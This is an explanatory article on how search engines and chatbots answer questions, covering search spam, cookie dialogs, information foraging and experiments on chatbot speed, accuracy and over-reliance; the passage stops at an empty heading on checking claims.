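# Chatbot answers and search results: why people prefer the quick answer, and what it costs in checking

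## How a search engine and a chatbot each answer a question

A search engine is a program that finds web pages matching a person's words and lists them in order of estimated usefulness. A chatbot is a program that replies in prose. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on a language model, which is software that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. For about three decades, the search engine was the usual way to look something up online. The two have now begun to merge. Many chatbots search the web before replying, and Google often shows an AI-written answer above its links.

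Answering a question involves finding pages that might contain the answer, selecting the ones worth reading, comparing their contents, and judging what to believe. Search engines and chatbots divide these four jobs differently between the user and the software, and most of the arguments about them concern that division.

The question "Does traction help low back pain?" illustrates the differences between a search engine and a chatbot. Traction means pulling on the spine, by hand or with a motorised pulley, to widen the gaps between its joints. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) used the question in an experiment on search because it has a clear reference answer from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. Cochrane's *Traction for low-back pain* covers 32 trials with 2,762 people and concludes that traction makes little or no difference to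 pain, daily functioning or return to work. It rates the evidence as very low to moderate in quality. A good answer is therefore "probably not", with a note that many of the trials are weak.

### Ranked search

Ranked search returns an ordered list of web links with short extracts, and most of its work happens before anyone enters a query. Google's guide for website owners divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. There is no central register of web pages, so a program called Googlebot finds them by following links from pages it has already visited and by reading lists that site owners submit. It skips pages that their owners have blocked it from visiting, and it may fail to reach pages behind a login. Other software then analyses each page's text, images and title, groups near-identical pages, and picks one to represent each group. The results are stored in an index, a database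 spread over thousands of computers, though not every page is included.

When someone asks the question about traction, the software searches this index, not the live web. It ranks the matching pages by hundreds of factors, including the user's language, location and device. Google states that nobody can pay for a higher ranking, though advertisements may appear on the same results page.

For the back pain question, a page of search results might offer the Cochrane review, a hospital's advice on backs, a clinic that sells traction sessions and a shop with a home traction device. The extract under each link comes from the linked page. The software finds the pages and also does much of the selecting, because people rarely look past the first ten results and often not past the first three, as Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) note in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative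 AI*. The user still has to compare and judge the results by opening some pages, noticing that the clinic has something to sell, and weighing its promises against the review's 32 trials. The links are ranked by the estimated relevance and quality of their pages, which does not tell the user whether traction works.

### A chatbot from memory

A chatbot answering from memory is a language model that relies on patterns it learned in training, without looking anything up. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable. The trained model is a very large set of numbers and contains no library of pages. It answers the question about traction piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the question and the reply so far.

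The reply may well be right, since many texts about back pain report that traction does little, and the model's predictions will lean that way. But none of its sentences can be traced to a source. Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) explain in *Rethinking Search* that a model trained only on sequences of words learns assertions without learning which documents they came from, which is why they call such models dilettantes. The finding, selecting and comparing all happened during training, and nobody can inspect how they shaped a single answer. The user still has to judge the reply, and can rely only on how plausible it sounds, what they already know, or a fresh search.

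How much this matters depends on the question. Kirsten and colleagues asked several systems for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a setup where it can choose whether to search, ran no searches and got every capital right. Google's AI Overview, which does draw on web pages, gave Atlanta as the capital of Georgia, the country. But the same GPT-4o setup failed on news. Asked in September 2025 for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, it reported that he was alive. These models are now more than a year old, and Google has since moved its search engine to the Gemini 4 generation, but newer models answering from memory still miss events that happen after their training ends. Traction falls somewhere between capitals and news. The evidence changes slowly, but Cochrane has revised its review more than once, and a reader can't tell which version shaped an answer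 from memory.

### A chatbot with search

A chatbot with search fetches web pages for the question and writes its answer from them, usually with links. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. The software first rewrites the question as one or more search queries. Google calls sending several queries at once "query fan-out". In its example, a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model may search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. The traction question might turn into searches for trials of traction, its side effects, and its use in sciatica, which is back pain that runs down the leg.

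A search index then returns matching pages, and the software picks passages from them and adds these to the model's input with the user's question. The model still predicts its reply word by word, but the text it continues now includes the relevant passages. Links to some of the pages appear beside the sentences or at the end of the reply.

Bink and colleagues built a small system of this kind for their experiment. It passed the extracts that a search service returned for a participant's query to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, which wrote a summary for the top of the page. The researchers also instructed the model to give the wrong answer whenever a participant asked the medical question directly, to see who would rely on it. Their setup shows that retrieving good material and writing from it faithfully are separate steps, so retrieved passages make a correct answer more likely but don't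 guarantee one.

When a chatbot searches the web, it finds, selects and compares the sources. The comparison is the least visible step. The chatbot can merge a trial result from Cochrane and a clinic's promise into one sentence, such as "some people find relief, though the evidence is limited", and the reader cannot tell that the first half came from a seller. The user still has to judge the answer, but now has links to help.

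Some chatbots can search the web but don't do so for every question. Kirsten and colleagues compared systems that always search with a GPT-4o setup that searched only for some questions. Across their collections of queries, the typical answer from that setup had no links, while the typical AI Overview had about nine. A user may therefore think an answer comes from the web when it comes from the model's training, and the absence of links is often the only clue.

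### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google's two AI answer products, AI Overviews and AI Mode, both belong with the chatbots that search. An AI Overview is a summary that Google places on an ordinary results page, usually at the top, above the ranked links. In AI Mode, Google's conversational search, an AI answer replaces the list of links, and the user can ask follow-up questions. Google's *AI features and your website* describes AI Overviews as a way to get the gist of a topic and AI Mode as suited to questions that need comparison or several steps. The two may use different models and techniques, so the same question can produce different answers and links.

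Google shows AI Overviews automatically, but only for some searches. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. If health searches follow the general pattern, someone who types "Does traction help low back pain?" is much more likely to see an overview than someone who types "traction back pain". Google has acknowledged that it holds back overviews on sensitive or fast-changing topics, but it does not publish the criteria. Xu and colleagues also point out that many readers may not realise that a machine wrote the summary.

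Google changed how its search results lead into chatbot conversation several times in 2026. Its *Just ask anything* announced that mobile users could ask a follow-up question directly from an AI Overview and be taken to AI Mode. By May, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, desktop users worldwide could do the same. In August, Kerns (2026) found in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that asking for a definition on a desktop brought up a fully expanded overview, which often filled the browser window, so users had to scroll to reach any linked result. A month later, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages* that some ordinary-looking links at the foot of overviews opened AI Mode instead of a website.

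Google has also made changes in the other direction. In October, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources for both products. *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) described the main change as more links inside the text of the answer.

### True, supported and checkable

Links encourage readers to treat an answer as sound, but that impression mixes up several properties. Provenance is the record of who published a piece of information, when, and on what basis. The Cochrane review has a full record, with eight named authors, August 2012 as the end of the search for trials, and grades for the quality of the evidence. Verifiability is how easily a reader can confirm a claim from the sources the answer provides. Citation support is narrower and concerns whether the linked page contains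 or backs the claim. It can fail because the page contradicts the claim or because the page does not address it, a distinction that Xu and colleagues draw in their checks.

None of these is the same as truth. Four invented answers to the traction question show how the properties come apart.

| Answer and link | True? | Does the link support it? | Can the reader check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Traction makes little difference", no link | Yes | There is no link | Only by starting a new search |
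| "Traction makes little difference", link to a page on posture | Yes | No | The link is no help |
| "Traction relieves back pain", link to a clinic that sells it | No | Yes | Yes, but the clinic's page will confirm the error |
| "Traction makes little difference", link to the Cochrane review | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The clinic's case is awkward because a careful reader who clicks through and finds the claim on the page may become more confident in something false. Good sources can cause a milder version of this problem. An earlier edition of the Cochrane review, *Traction for low‐back pain with or without sciatica*, covered 24 trials and reported moderate evidence that autotraction, in which patients do the pulling themselves, beat mechanical traction for people with sciatica. The later review, with 32 trials, has no such finding in its summary and reports no difference between manual and mechanical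 traction. A chatbot could cite the earlier edition accurately, and only the date would alert a reader to the problem.

Dates tend to get lost as findings pass from one publication to the next. Cochrane's overview of 31 of its own reviews, *Non-pharmacological and non-surgical treatments for low back pain in adults*, is current to April 2023, but ten of those reviews were more than 15 years old. A summary for family doctors, *Nonpharmacologic and Nonsurgical Treatment of Low Back Pain in Adults*, fairly condensed the overview's result on acute pain to one sentence, saying that traction did no better than placebo for pain intensity. If a chatbot then shortens this to "studies show traction doesn't work", the reader can't tell that the claim is about acute pain or how old the trials are.

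### The dispute over replacing the list

Before these products existed, Metzler and colleagues, all at Google Research, complained that search engines only point to places where answers might be. They argued that sorting through a ranked list takes mental effort and that people would rather ask an expert. They proposed a single model to handle indexing, retrieval and ranking. It would learn which documents go with which words, so it could write an answer and cite evidence for it, as a good Wikipedia article does. Their example was a question about the benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returned relevant documents, while a language model of the time returned a fluent paragraph with no indication of how authoritative it was. Their system would write the paragraph and cite sources for it. They considered showing where information came from to be one mark of a good response.

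Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington replied the next year in *Situating Search* (2022). They argued that a model that predicts words cannot reason about numbers or time, which no longer holds for later models. They also argued that finding information quickly is neither the only goal of searching nor the main one. They imagined a tenant who asks who can help prevent an eviction. A list of results shows government offices, religious and secular charities and predatory firms side by side, and the tenant learns what kinds of help exist by looking through it, whereas a single composed answer hides that range.

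Their other example was a caller in the United States who wants the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, unaware that each service takes only patients with certain insurance or hospitals. In the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), Bender described a friend who waited on hold for a long time to reach a nurse who could not help for this reason, and argued that a page of links would have made the different plans easy to spot. This example is somewhat weaker now, since a chatbot can ask which plan the caller has before it answers. The tenant example has weakened less, because the tenant does not yet know what to ask for, and a better answer to the question as typed does not show them the alternatives.

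Google's products follow neither paper closely. AI Overviews and AI Mode still depend on the index that Metzler and colleagues wanted to absorb into the model, and Google tells site owners that both features rest on its core ranking systems. The part of the proposal that reached the public is the direct answer with references. Shah and Bender continued to object, and in *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024) they worried that the field was adopting the technology without enough study of the uses it should serve. When Google merged AI and web search more tightly in May 2026, its head of search, Liz Reid, promised the best of both. Critics in a Michigan Public report (2026) repeated the objections of 2022, that readers would find it harder to see where information came from and would have less say in what they read.

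## The work of getting an answer from a page of links

A results page for "Does traction help low back pain?" gives readers links and short extracts, which they have to compare and judge themselves. Search friction is the time and effort it takes to get from the question to an answer. It consists of small tasks, most of which take seconds.

The reader starts by choosing search terms. Someone who doesn't know the term "traction" may type "back stretching machine" and get mostly links to shops. To reach the first ordinary link, the reader has to scroll past any advertisements, which for this query might be from clinics and device makers, and sometimes past an AI Overview that fills the window. Few people go past the first ten links.

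The reader then has to guess which results are worth opening from a title, a web address and a line or two of text, and which are search spam, meaning pages that exist to rank well and earn money rather than to inform. The two are hard to tell apart even with the whole site on screen. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) sorted the websites that search engines returned most often for product queries into seven classes, including magazines, review farms and spam. Two of the researchers sorted the sites independently and agreed on about three in four. They differed most often over whether a site was a magazine or a review farm.

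Opening a page brings interruptions. In Europe a consent dialog usually comes first, and a newsletter pop-up or a paywall may follow. A paywall hides the text until the reader pays, so the visit can end with nothing gained. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found mailing-list software on 7.1% of websites that were not mostly machine-written, and subscription or donation links on 8.6%, which gives a rough idea of how common such requests are. Neither figure counts pop-ups or paywalls directly, and many publishers run their own systems, so the share of sites that interrupt readers is probably higher.

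Once the page is open, the reader looks for the line that answers the question. The product pages in the study by Bevendorff and colleagues averaged roughly 1,200 to 2,000 words, and longer pages tended to rank higher. Reading one at an ordinary 240 words a minute takes five to eight minutes, so people skim the headings. Headings helped slightly less on the higher-ranked pages, because they shared fewer words with the text below them. A careful reader then repeats this on a second website, which has its own layout and dialog.

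### How affiliate income produces search spam

An affiliate link leads to a shop and carries a code that identifies the site it came from. If the reader buys something, or in some schemes just clicks, the shop pays that site a commission. The commission is the same whether the site spent a month testing ten pairs of headphones or an hour rewording ten product descriptions. The site's income depends mostly on how many visitors it gets, and a high position in search results brings many of them.

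Search engine optimisation (SEO) means adjusting pages so that search engines rank them higher. Much of it is harmless, such as clear headings and fast loading. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use it. But a site that earns commissions can often gain more from SEO than from better reviews. Bevendorff and colleagues add that readers already trust their search engine, so pages near the top gain trust they haven't earned. Some spammers also build pages for rare queries, which have little competition.

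To see how far this had gone, the researchers used two public catalogues of product types to build 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". From August 2022 to September 2023, they repeatedly saved the top 20 results for these queries from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They counted links to nine large affiliate networks and measured features of the text, such as length and variety of vocabulary. For comparison, they ran the same queries through a simple research search engine that covered a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

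Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages from Google, 42% from Bing, 41% from DuckDuckGo and 18% from the simple engine, compared with only about 2% of pages in the wider collection. Asking for the "best" of something therefore explains part of the concentration of affiliate links. The rest is consistent with sites tailoring their pages to the big search engines, although the fixed collection also contained fewer reviews to find. Of the 45 sites that appeared most often in Google's results, the researchers counted one as an authentic review site and 11 as review farms or spam. For Bing, 23 of 62 sites were review farms or spam.

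Higher-ranked pages also had more affiliate links and more repetitive text. The correlations are close to perfect, but they compare averages over many thousands of results at each position, so they do not predict where a particular page will rank.

Over the year, Google's ranking updates removed many spam sites, but affiliate pages gradually returned until the next update. Bing sharply cut its most link-heavy pages between February and August 2023. The researchers concluded that Google had, if anything, reduced affiliate spam somewhat, while vocabulary grew steadily poorer on all three engines. Their study predates AI Overviews and covers searches where commissions are most tempting, so its percentages can't be assumed to apply to a question about back pain.

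### Machine-written pages in the results

With language models, writing a page costs almost nothing. Google's spam policies have covered "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages to gain rankings, since March 2024. A study by He and Govindan measured how many such sites still reach readers. Between February and August 2025, they searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions taken from wikiHow article titles and visited the sites in the top 20 results.

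Their software scores the prose on 15 pages of each site by how closely it resembles the output of a language model, then classifies the site by the distribution of those scores. Judging whole sites produces fewer errors than judging single pages. In tests on sites archived in 2014, before such models were in wide use, the software wrongly flagged about one in 800. Of the 18,169 sites with enough English prose to judge, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the questions and in the top 20 for 63.5%. Bing ranked these sites almost as high as other sites, with a median position of 12 compared with 11.

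The true figures are higher, because the free detector misses text from newer models. It flagged none of the 67 sites that He and Govindan built with the website company Wix's AI tools in September 2026, and it also missed the sites they wrote with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector recognised the new Wix pages, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made a broader count in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, using 5.1 million pages sampled from a public archive of the web. They combined two detectors and corrected for their known error rates. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the most linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the European Union's, and 27.5% on the least linked, mostly small businesses, local groups and personal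 pages. Search engines tend to favour well-linked sites, so the share in search results may differ. The figures also include pages that a person wrote and a model only polished.

A machine-written page isn't necessarily spam, since a plumber may use a model to describe the firm's services accurately. He and Govindan found that mostly machine-written sites were less likely than others to seek subscribers or build a mailing list, and tended to make their money from single visits. Search engines bring in such visits. The same pages can also become sources for AI answers.

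### What consent dialogs ask for

Many sites store cookies on a visitor's device, which are small files that let them recognise a returning browser. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, as amended in 2009, generally requires a site to get informed consent before it stores information on a device or reads it back. Strictly necessary uses, such as remembering the contents of a shopping basket, are exempt. Legiscope's *Cookie Banner Fatigue* explains that the law does not prescribe a banner. If the data relate to an identifiable person, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies, and it requires consent to be freely given and unambiguous.

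Many consent dialogs make accepting the easiest choice. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) measured the effect with a browser extension that showed 563 Chrome users in the United States its own dialogs, with randomly varied designs, and passed their choices on to websites where it could. When "accept", "reject" and "settings" were all visible, people browsing normally accepted everything 61% of the time, closed the window 22% of the time and rejected 14% of the time. Moving "reject" behind the settings button cut rejections by 9.4 percentage points, about two-thirds, while changes to colour and order had much smaller effects. An earlier study cited in the paper found this kind of obstruction in 78.5% of dialogs.

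Just over half of the participants thought that closing the window meant refusing cookies, but most American sites treat it as acceptance.

People took an average of 7.34 seconds to deal with a consent dialog that showed every option upfront, and having to click into the settings increased that by more than half. Someone who checks three unfamiliar sites about traction and has to open the settings to refuse tracking on each could spend half a minute on dialogs. The participants were Americans, who see few of these dialogs, so they may have been slower than Europeans, who see many more.

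The share of sites that show a dialog is less certain. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts it at 41% of active European websites in one calculation and 85% of the sites people visit in another. Both could be right if busy sites are more likely to show one. But the 41% comes from an evaluation made before the GDPR took effect in 2018, and the 85% comes from an earlier version of Legiscope's web page.

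### Adding up the seconds

Totals for whole populations make consent dialogs look enormous. The Commission's document arrives at 334 million hours a year for the EU. It assumes that each user visits 100 websites a month, that 85 of them show a dialog and that each dialog takes 3.5 seconds. Over 12 months that makes 3,570 seconds, just under an hour, which the Commission multiplies by 337.5 million users. Farronato and colleagues, who value Americans' time at $36 an hour, reach a cost of $4 a week per person. The two calculations differ more than their similar methods suggest:

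| Input | European Commission | Farronato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Websites per person | 100 a month | 53 a week |
| Share with a dialog | 85% | 100%, a hypothetical |
| Seconds per dialog | 3.5 | 7.34 |
| Hours per person per year | About 1 | About 5.6 |

Both calculations count a site again each new month or week, although many sites remember a visitor's choice. The Commission took its number of sites and its 85% from Legiscope, whose page then gave a headline total of 575 million hours. Legiscope has since removed that total and now warns that nobody can infer a reliable EU-wide figure without measuring how often people see dialogs and how long the dialogs take.

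The Commission's conversion of hours into money has further problems. It multiplies the hours by €33.50 to get €11.2 billion, then takes 30% to 70% of that because most browsing happens in people's free time. Its method calls for after-tax pay, but the €33.50 comes from Eurostat's data on what an hour of labour costs the employer. It also gives the upper end of the range as €5.6 billion, which is 50% of €11.2 billion; 70% would be €7.8 billion. Elsewhere it attributes savings of €500 million a year to 200 million users of browser settings, but its own table gives that sum for 50 million users. Euronews (2026) called the productivity estimate slightly inflated, which understates the problems. The figures for seconds per dialog are more reliable, and they measure the delay that someone looking up traction actually faces.

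### Where the cookie reform stands

The Commission proposed changes to the cookie rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends many EU digital laws. The AI part of the package, which changes deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The cookie reform belongs to the data part, which is still a proposal.

Under the Commission's plan, sites would no longer need consent for some low-risk purposes, such as basic visitor statistics and security. Visitors could refuse with one click, and the site could not ask again for six months. People could also set their preference once in the browser, which would send it to every site, though media companies could still ask each visitor. The Commission expected half of private websites to be able to drop their consent dialogs.

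National governments have rejected the browser setting. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, reported that the Council, where the governments negotiate, removed it in June 2026 and that a coalition of 19 groups wanted it back. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the position the Council agreed on 21 October keeps the existing directive, adds exemptions for purposes such as audience measurement, and bars sites from asking again for four months after a visitor accepts or refuses. Rudl expects some dialogs to disappear but tracking to become easier in some cases. Germany and France had opposed the browser setting because they feared it would harm European businesses. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position.

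The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. In October its political groups were still far apart, according to Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. For now, visitors to European websites face the old rules. The setting that the governments removed, a single choice for the whole browser, is the change that Farronato and colleagues found most valuable. They estimated that it would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than the best possible site-by-site dialog, mainly because it saves time. That estimate depends on how often people see dialogs, so it has the same weakness as the other totals.

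### Why a few seconds can end a search

Seven seconds is a short time to spend getting a correct answer about one's back, yet such delays matter. Information foraging theory, which Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in the 1990s, offers an explanation. They borrowed it from biologists' models of how animals feed. A bird in a berry bush finds berries more slowly the longer it stays, and at some point it does better to fly to another bush. Pirolli and Card treated web pages and document collections as the bushes, or "patches", and useful information as the food.

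In its basic form, the theory says that people act as if to maximize

R = G / (T_between + T_within)

where G is the value of the information gained, T_between is the time spent getting from one patch to the next, and T_within is the time spent reading inside patches. Consent dialogs, slow pages and pop-ups all add to T_between. The best moment to leave a patch is when its yield per second falls to the average rate available elsewhere. Readers can't know in advance what a page will yield, so they estimate it from cues such as titles and extracts, which Pirolli and Card called information scent. Search spam spoils these cues by giving a thin page the title of a thorough one.

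A short delay can change whether a reader opens another page. Suppose the first page about traction is worth 10 points to the reader and a second page, which mostly confirms it, is worth 3. Each takes 40 seconds to open and skim, and the reader's next-best use of time is worth 0.07 points a second. The second page yields 3/40, or 0.075 points a second, so the reader opens it. If a seven-second dialog appears before each page, the second page yields 3/47, or about 0.064, and the reader stops after the first, which still yields about 0.21. The reader misses the second page's evidence because that page was barely worth opening even without the dialog.

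Research on search engines gives the idea some support. Many measures of search quality assume that users gain value from each result they look at until they decide to stop. Bevendorff and colleagues cite work by Azzopardi and colleagues (2018) that used information foraging to account for the effort of dealing with a cluttered results page and predicted more accurately where people stop.

The experiment on consent dialogs is a weak test of whether the dialogs put people off browsing. Participants visited an average of 53 websites both in the week before the study and in the week when the extension showed them dialogs, and the researchers concluded that browsing had barely changed. However, the median fell from 49 to 38. The study had no comparison group without dialogs, so the drop could have other causes. Weekly website counts also don't show how many pages people open for a single question.

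### What the reader sees on the way

Some of these steps inform the reader more than others. Dismissing a consent dialog teaches nothing about traction, but reading down the list shows that a hospital, a clinic and a reviewing organisation all have pages on it, much as Shah and Bender's tenant learns from a list what kinds of help exist. The Cochrane page gives its authors' names and the date of its last search for trials, while the clinic's page probably has a booking button. In the product study, every page the researchers inspected with more than 100 affiliate links came from a spam site. A reader who opens such a page can see the shop links, but a summary of its text would leave them out.

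People do respond to some of these signals. Participants in the cookie experiment were three percentage points more willing to accept cookies from sites they had heard of, and a further seven points from sites they normally visited. In a study of medical websites that Bevendorff and colleagues describe, people rated heavily optimised pages as less expert.

Publishers can also fake the signals that readers trust. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and together held more than 290,000 articles. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another site, CGS.org, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. A reader who relied on the old name or an author's portrait would be misled, and reading more of the same site might not correct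 the mistake.

Opening another site can show that sources disagree. Someone who opens only the clinic's page on traction will find a clear answer and a price list. They will see the conflict when they also open the Cochrane review, but that second visit is the one they are most likely to skip when each page takes a few more seconds.

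## Speed, effort and accuracy when the two are compared in experiments

Searching takes time because people have to choose links, dismiss dialogs and skim pages, and a chatbot removes most of that work. Since 2023, several research teams have measured the time saved by giving people the same questions and different tools. Most of them also marked the answers or asked people how they liked the tool. The fastest tool, the most accurate tool and the best-liked tool are often not the same. A person can finish sooner with a chatbot and enjoy it more but still get a wrong answer.

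### An early test with three kinds of question

Xu, Feng and Chen (2023), in *ChatGPT vs. Google*, built two websites. One copied ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered without searching the web. The other copied Google and returned ordinary lists of links. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned each person to one tool. After removing people who failed attention checks, they had 95 participants, 48 with the chatbot and 47 with the search tool. Participants were not allowed to use other tools or rely on their own knowledge.

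Participants had to find the name of the first woman in space and her age at the time, list five websites for booking a flight between Phoenix and Cincinnati, and check three statements from a news article. They timed themselves, and the chatbot group took an average of 11.35 minutes for all three tasks, while the search group took 18.75 minutes, about 65% longer. The chatbot group was faster on every task, and the server logs showed the same pattern.

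The average scores, out of 10, were much closer:

| Task | Chatbot group | Search group |
|---|---|---|
| First woman in space, and her age | 10.00 | 8.19 |
| Five sites for booking the flight | 9.81 | 9.74 |
| Three statements to check | 5.83 | 8.37 |
| Average of the three tasks | 8.55 | 8.77 |

The near-tie in the bottom row depends on generous marking of the flight task, where the researchers gave full credit for any working booking site. Most of the chatbot group's links led to travel companies' home pages, while the search group's links tended to open flights on the right route. When the researchers counted only links to the route itself, the chatbot group scored 5.00 and the search group 8.88. That would make the overall averages about 6.9 and 8.5. The averages also depend on the choice of tasks, since a test of only simple look-ups would have favoured the chatbot.

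The chatbot group found its tool more useful, enjoyable and satisfying than the search group found theirs. It also rated the quality of the information higher, at 5.90 against 4.62, although it had done worse at checking statements. The two groups trusted their tools about equally.

In a December 2023 revision of their paper, Xu, Feng and Chen added a second experiment in which people could use both tools. The results fell between those for each tool alone. Participants often picked the tool that suited the task. If they had always done so, their results would have matched those for the better tool on each task.

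### Looking up a single fact

All 48 people with the chatbot correctly named Valentina Tereshkova and gave her age as 26. For the search group, the top link led to a page that contained the answer, but the page mentioned several names and people often copied the wrong one. They made these mistakes while reading, a step that a chatbot removes.

Participants with doctorates did as well with the search tool as with the chatbot, while everyone else did worse with the search tool. Xu, Feng and Chen concluded that the chatbot evens out differences in skill. That is plausible for a question this simple, though splitting the 47 participants by education leaves only a handful in some groups.

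A chatbot does not always make look-ups faster. Zubair, Alhassan and Bello (2025), in *From Queries to Prompts*, had 24 students and staff from universities in northwest England use both Google and Microsoft's Copilot in a laboratory. The fact-finding tasks were to find the oldest bookshop in Lisbon and the least populated island in the Caribbean. People took about 64 seconds with Copilot and 54 with Google, but the difference could be due to chance.

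The researchers also measured mental effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding, rushed or frustrating a task felt. On a scale of 0 to 100, fact-finding scored 19.5 with Copilot and 12.9 with Google. The paper's abstract describes this as a higher mental load for the chatbot, but the overall difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. The only significant difference was in frustration, which was higher with Copilot. Pupil size, another sign of mental effort, showed no difference.

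In interviews, participants said they were frustrated because chatbots were slow and gave them a paragraph of context when they wanted a name. The real Google can show a short fact on the results page, whereas the copy that Xu, Feng and Chen built returned lists of links. This may explain why the chatbot saved so much time in their experiment and none in Manchester, since a chatbot saves little reading when a glance at the results page is enough.

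### Comparing options

Chatbots can save people more work on comparisons, because a person using ranked search has to collect several figures and often do some arithmetic. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested this with 90 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online jobs. Participants imagined that they ran an urban delivery service and made five choices, each between two SUVs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used a search engine built on Bing, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered from its training data.

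A choice took an estimated 3.4 minutes with the search engine and 1.6 minutes with the chatbot. The chatbot group sent fewer queries per choice, 1.9 against 2.5, but included more detail in each one. The researchers gave each query up to five points, one for every vehicle, measurement or calculation it included. Queries to the chatbot averaged 3.4 points and those to the search engine 1.8. Many people with the chatbot just asked which of the two vehicles had the higher ratio, and left the searching and the division to the software.

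On the first four pairs, people chose correctly 95% of the time with the chatbot and 92% with the search engine, which is not a reliable difference. They rated the overall experience 4.41 out of 5 with the chatbot and 3.10 with the search engine. For comparisons the model could handle, the chatbot halved the time without reducing accuracy.

Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *A New Era of Online Search?*, ran a much larger test in which 1,526 people, chosen to represent the US population, used either ChatGPT or Google for practical tasks. Participants had to pick the best of several options and could visit other websites. Those with ChatGPT were faster and more likely to find the right solution, and they used outside websites much less. Even so, people said they preferred Google.

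### When the chatbot has the figure wrong

The fifth pair of vehicles in the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues always included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. In trial runs, GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, as the question required. This error made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one. For this pair, 93% of people using the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the chatbot.

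Of the 51 people with the chatbot, 27 received wrong information and chose the wrong vehicle, while the other 24 received correct information and chose the right one. The records of what people typed show that nobody who received a wrong reply rechecked a figure. Among people who sent a single query, most of those who were misled had pasted in the question as the researchers had worded it, while those who got a correct reply had tended to reword it. The 11 people who sent four or more queries, probably asking for one measurement at a time, all received correct figures.

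This behaviour is called over-reliance, which means accepting an AI answer when it is wrong and a feasible check would have shown it. Its effect on a group's accuracy can be written as

A = p × a_right + (1 − p) × a_wrong

where p is the share of people who receive a correct reply, a_right is how often people choose correctly after a correct reply, and a_wrong is how often they do so after a wrong one. For the 4Runner, p was 24/51, a_right was 1 and a_wrong was 0, so A was 47%, exactly the model's own rate. People added nothing to it.

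The researchers chose the 4Runner because the model often failed on it, so the 47% doesn't estimate how often chatbot users go wrong in daily life. They also put it last, after four pairs on which the chatbot had mostly been right, when people had good reason to trust it. The low value of a_wrong does carry over to other settings. If people adopt the chatbot's reply, it matches ranked search on this kind of comparison once it is right about 93% of the time, which is how often the search group chose correctly.

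### Colouring the doubtful figures

In a second experiment, with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues tested a way to raise a_wrong. A low probability for a number in a language model's reply suggests that the model had other candidates, so the researchers marked a measurement in red if its probability was 50% or less. One group saw only these red marks, another also saw green marks on the other measurements, and a third saw plain text. All three used a chatbot, this time built on the older GPT-3 because OpenAI did not make the probabilities available for GPT-3.5.

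All three groups did well on two easy pairs of vehicles. On a third, harder pair, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours.

The colours worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. In the plain-text group, 19 people opened with a single question that covered the whole comparison. All of them got the easy second pair right and the hard pair wrong, and only two asked a meaningful follow-up question on either. In the coloured groups, 24 people opened this way on the easy pair and sent five meaningful follow-ups, while 31 did so on the hard pair and sent 15. The extra questions took some time, but people asked most of them on the hard pair, where they were needed.

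Asking again was unusually effective in this experiment. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the hard pair, so a second query would normally return the right figure. Even under these favourable conditions, more than 40% of those who saw the colours chose wrongly. In ordinary use, a model may repeat its mistake or assign a high probability to a wrong number, which would then appear in green and look reliable.

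The colours had at most a small effect on how much people liked the experience. People rated it 4.2 out of 5 with plain text, 3.9 with red marks and 3.7 with both colours, differences that could be due to chance. People who saw the marks were more likely to complain that the chatbot gave no sources.

### Checking a claim

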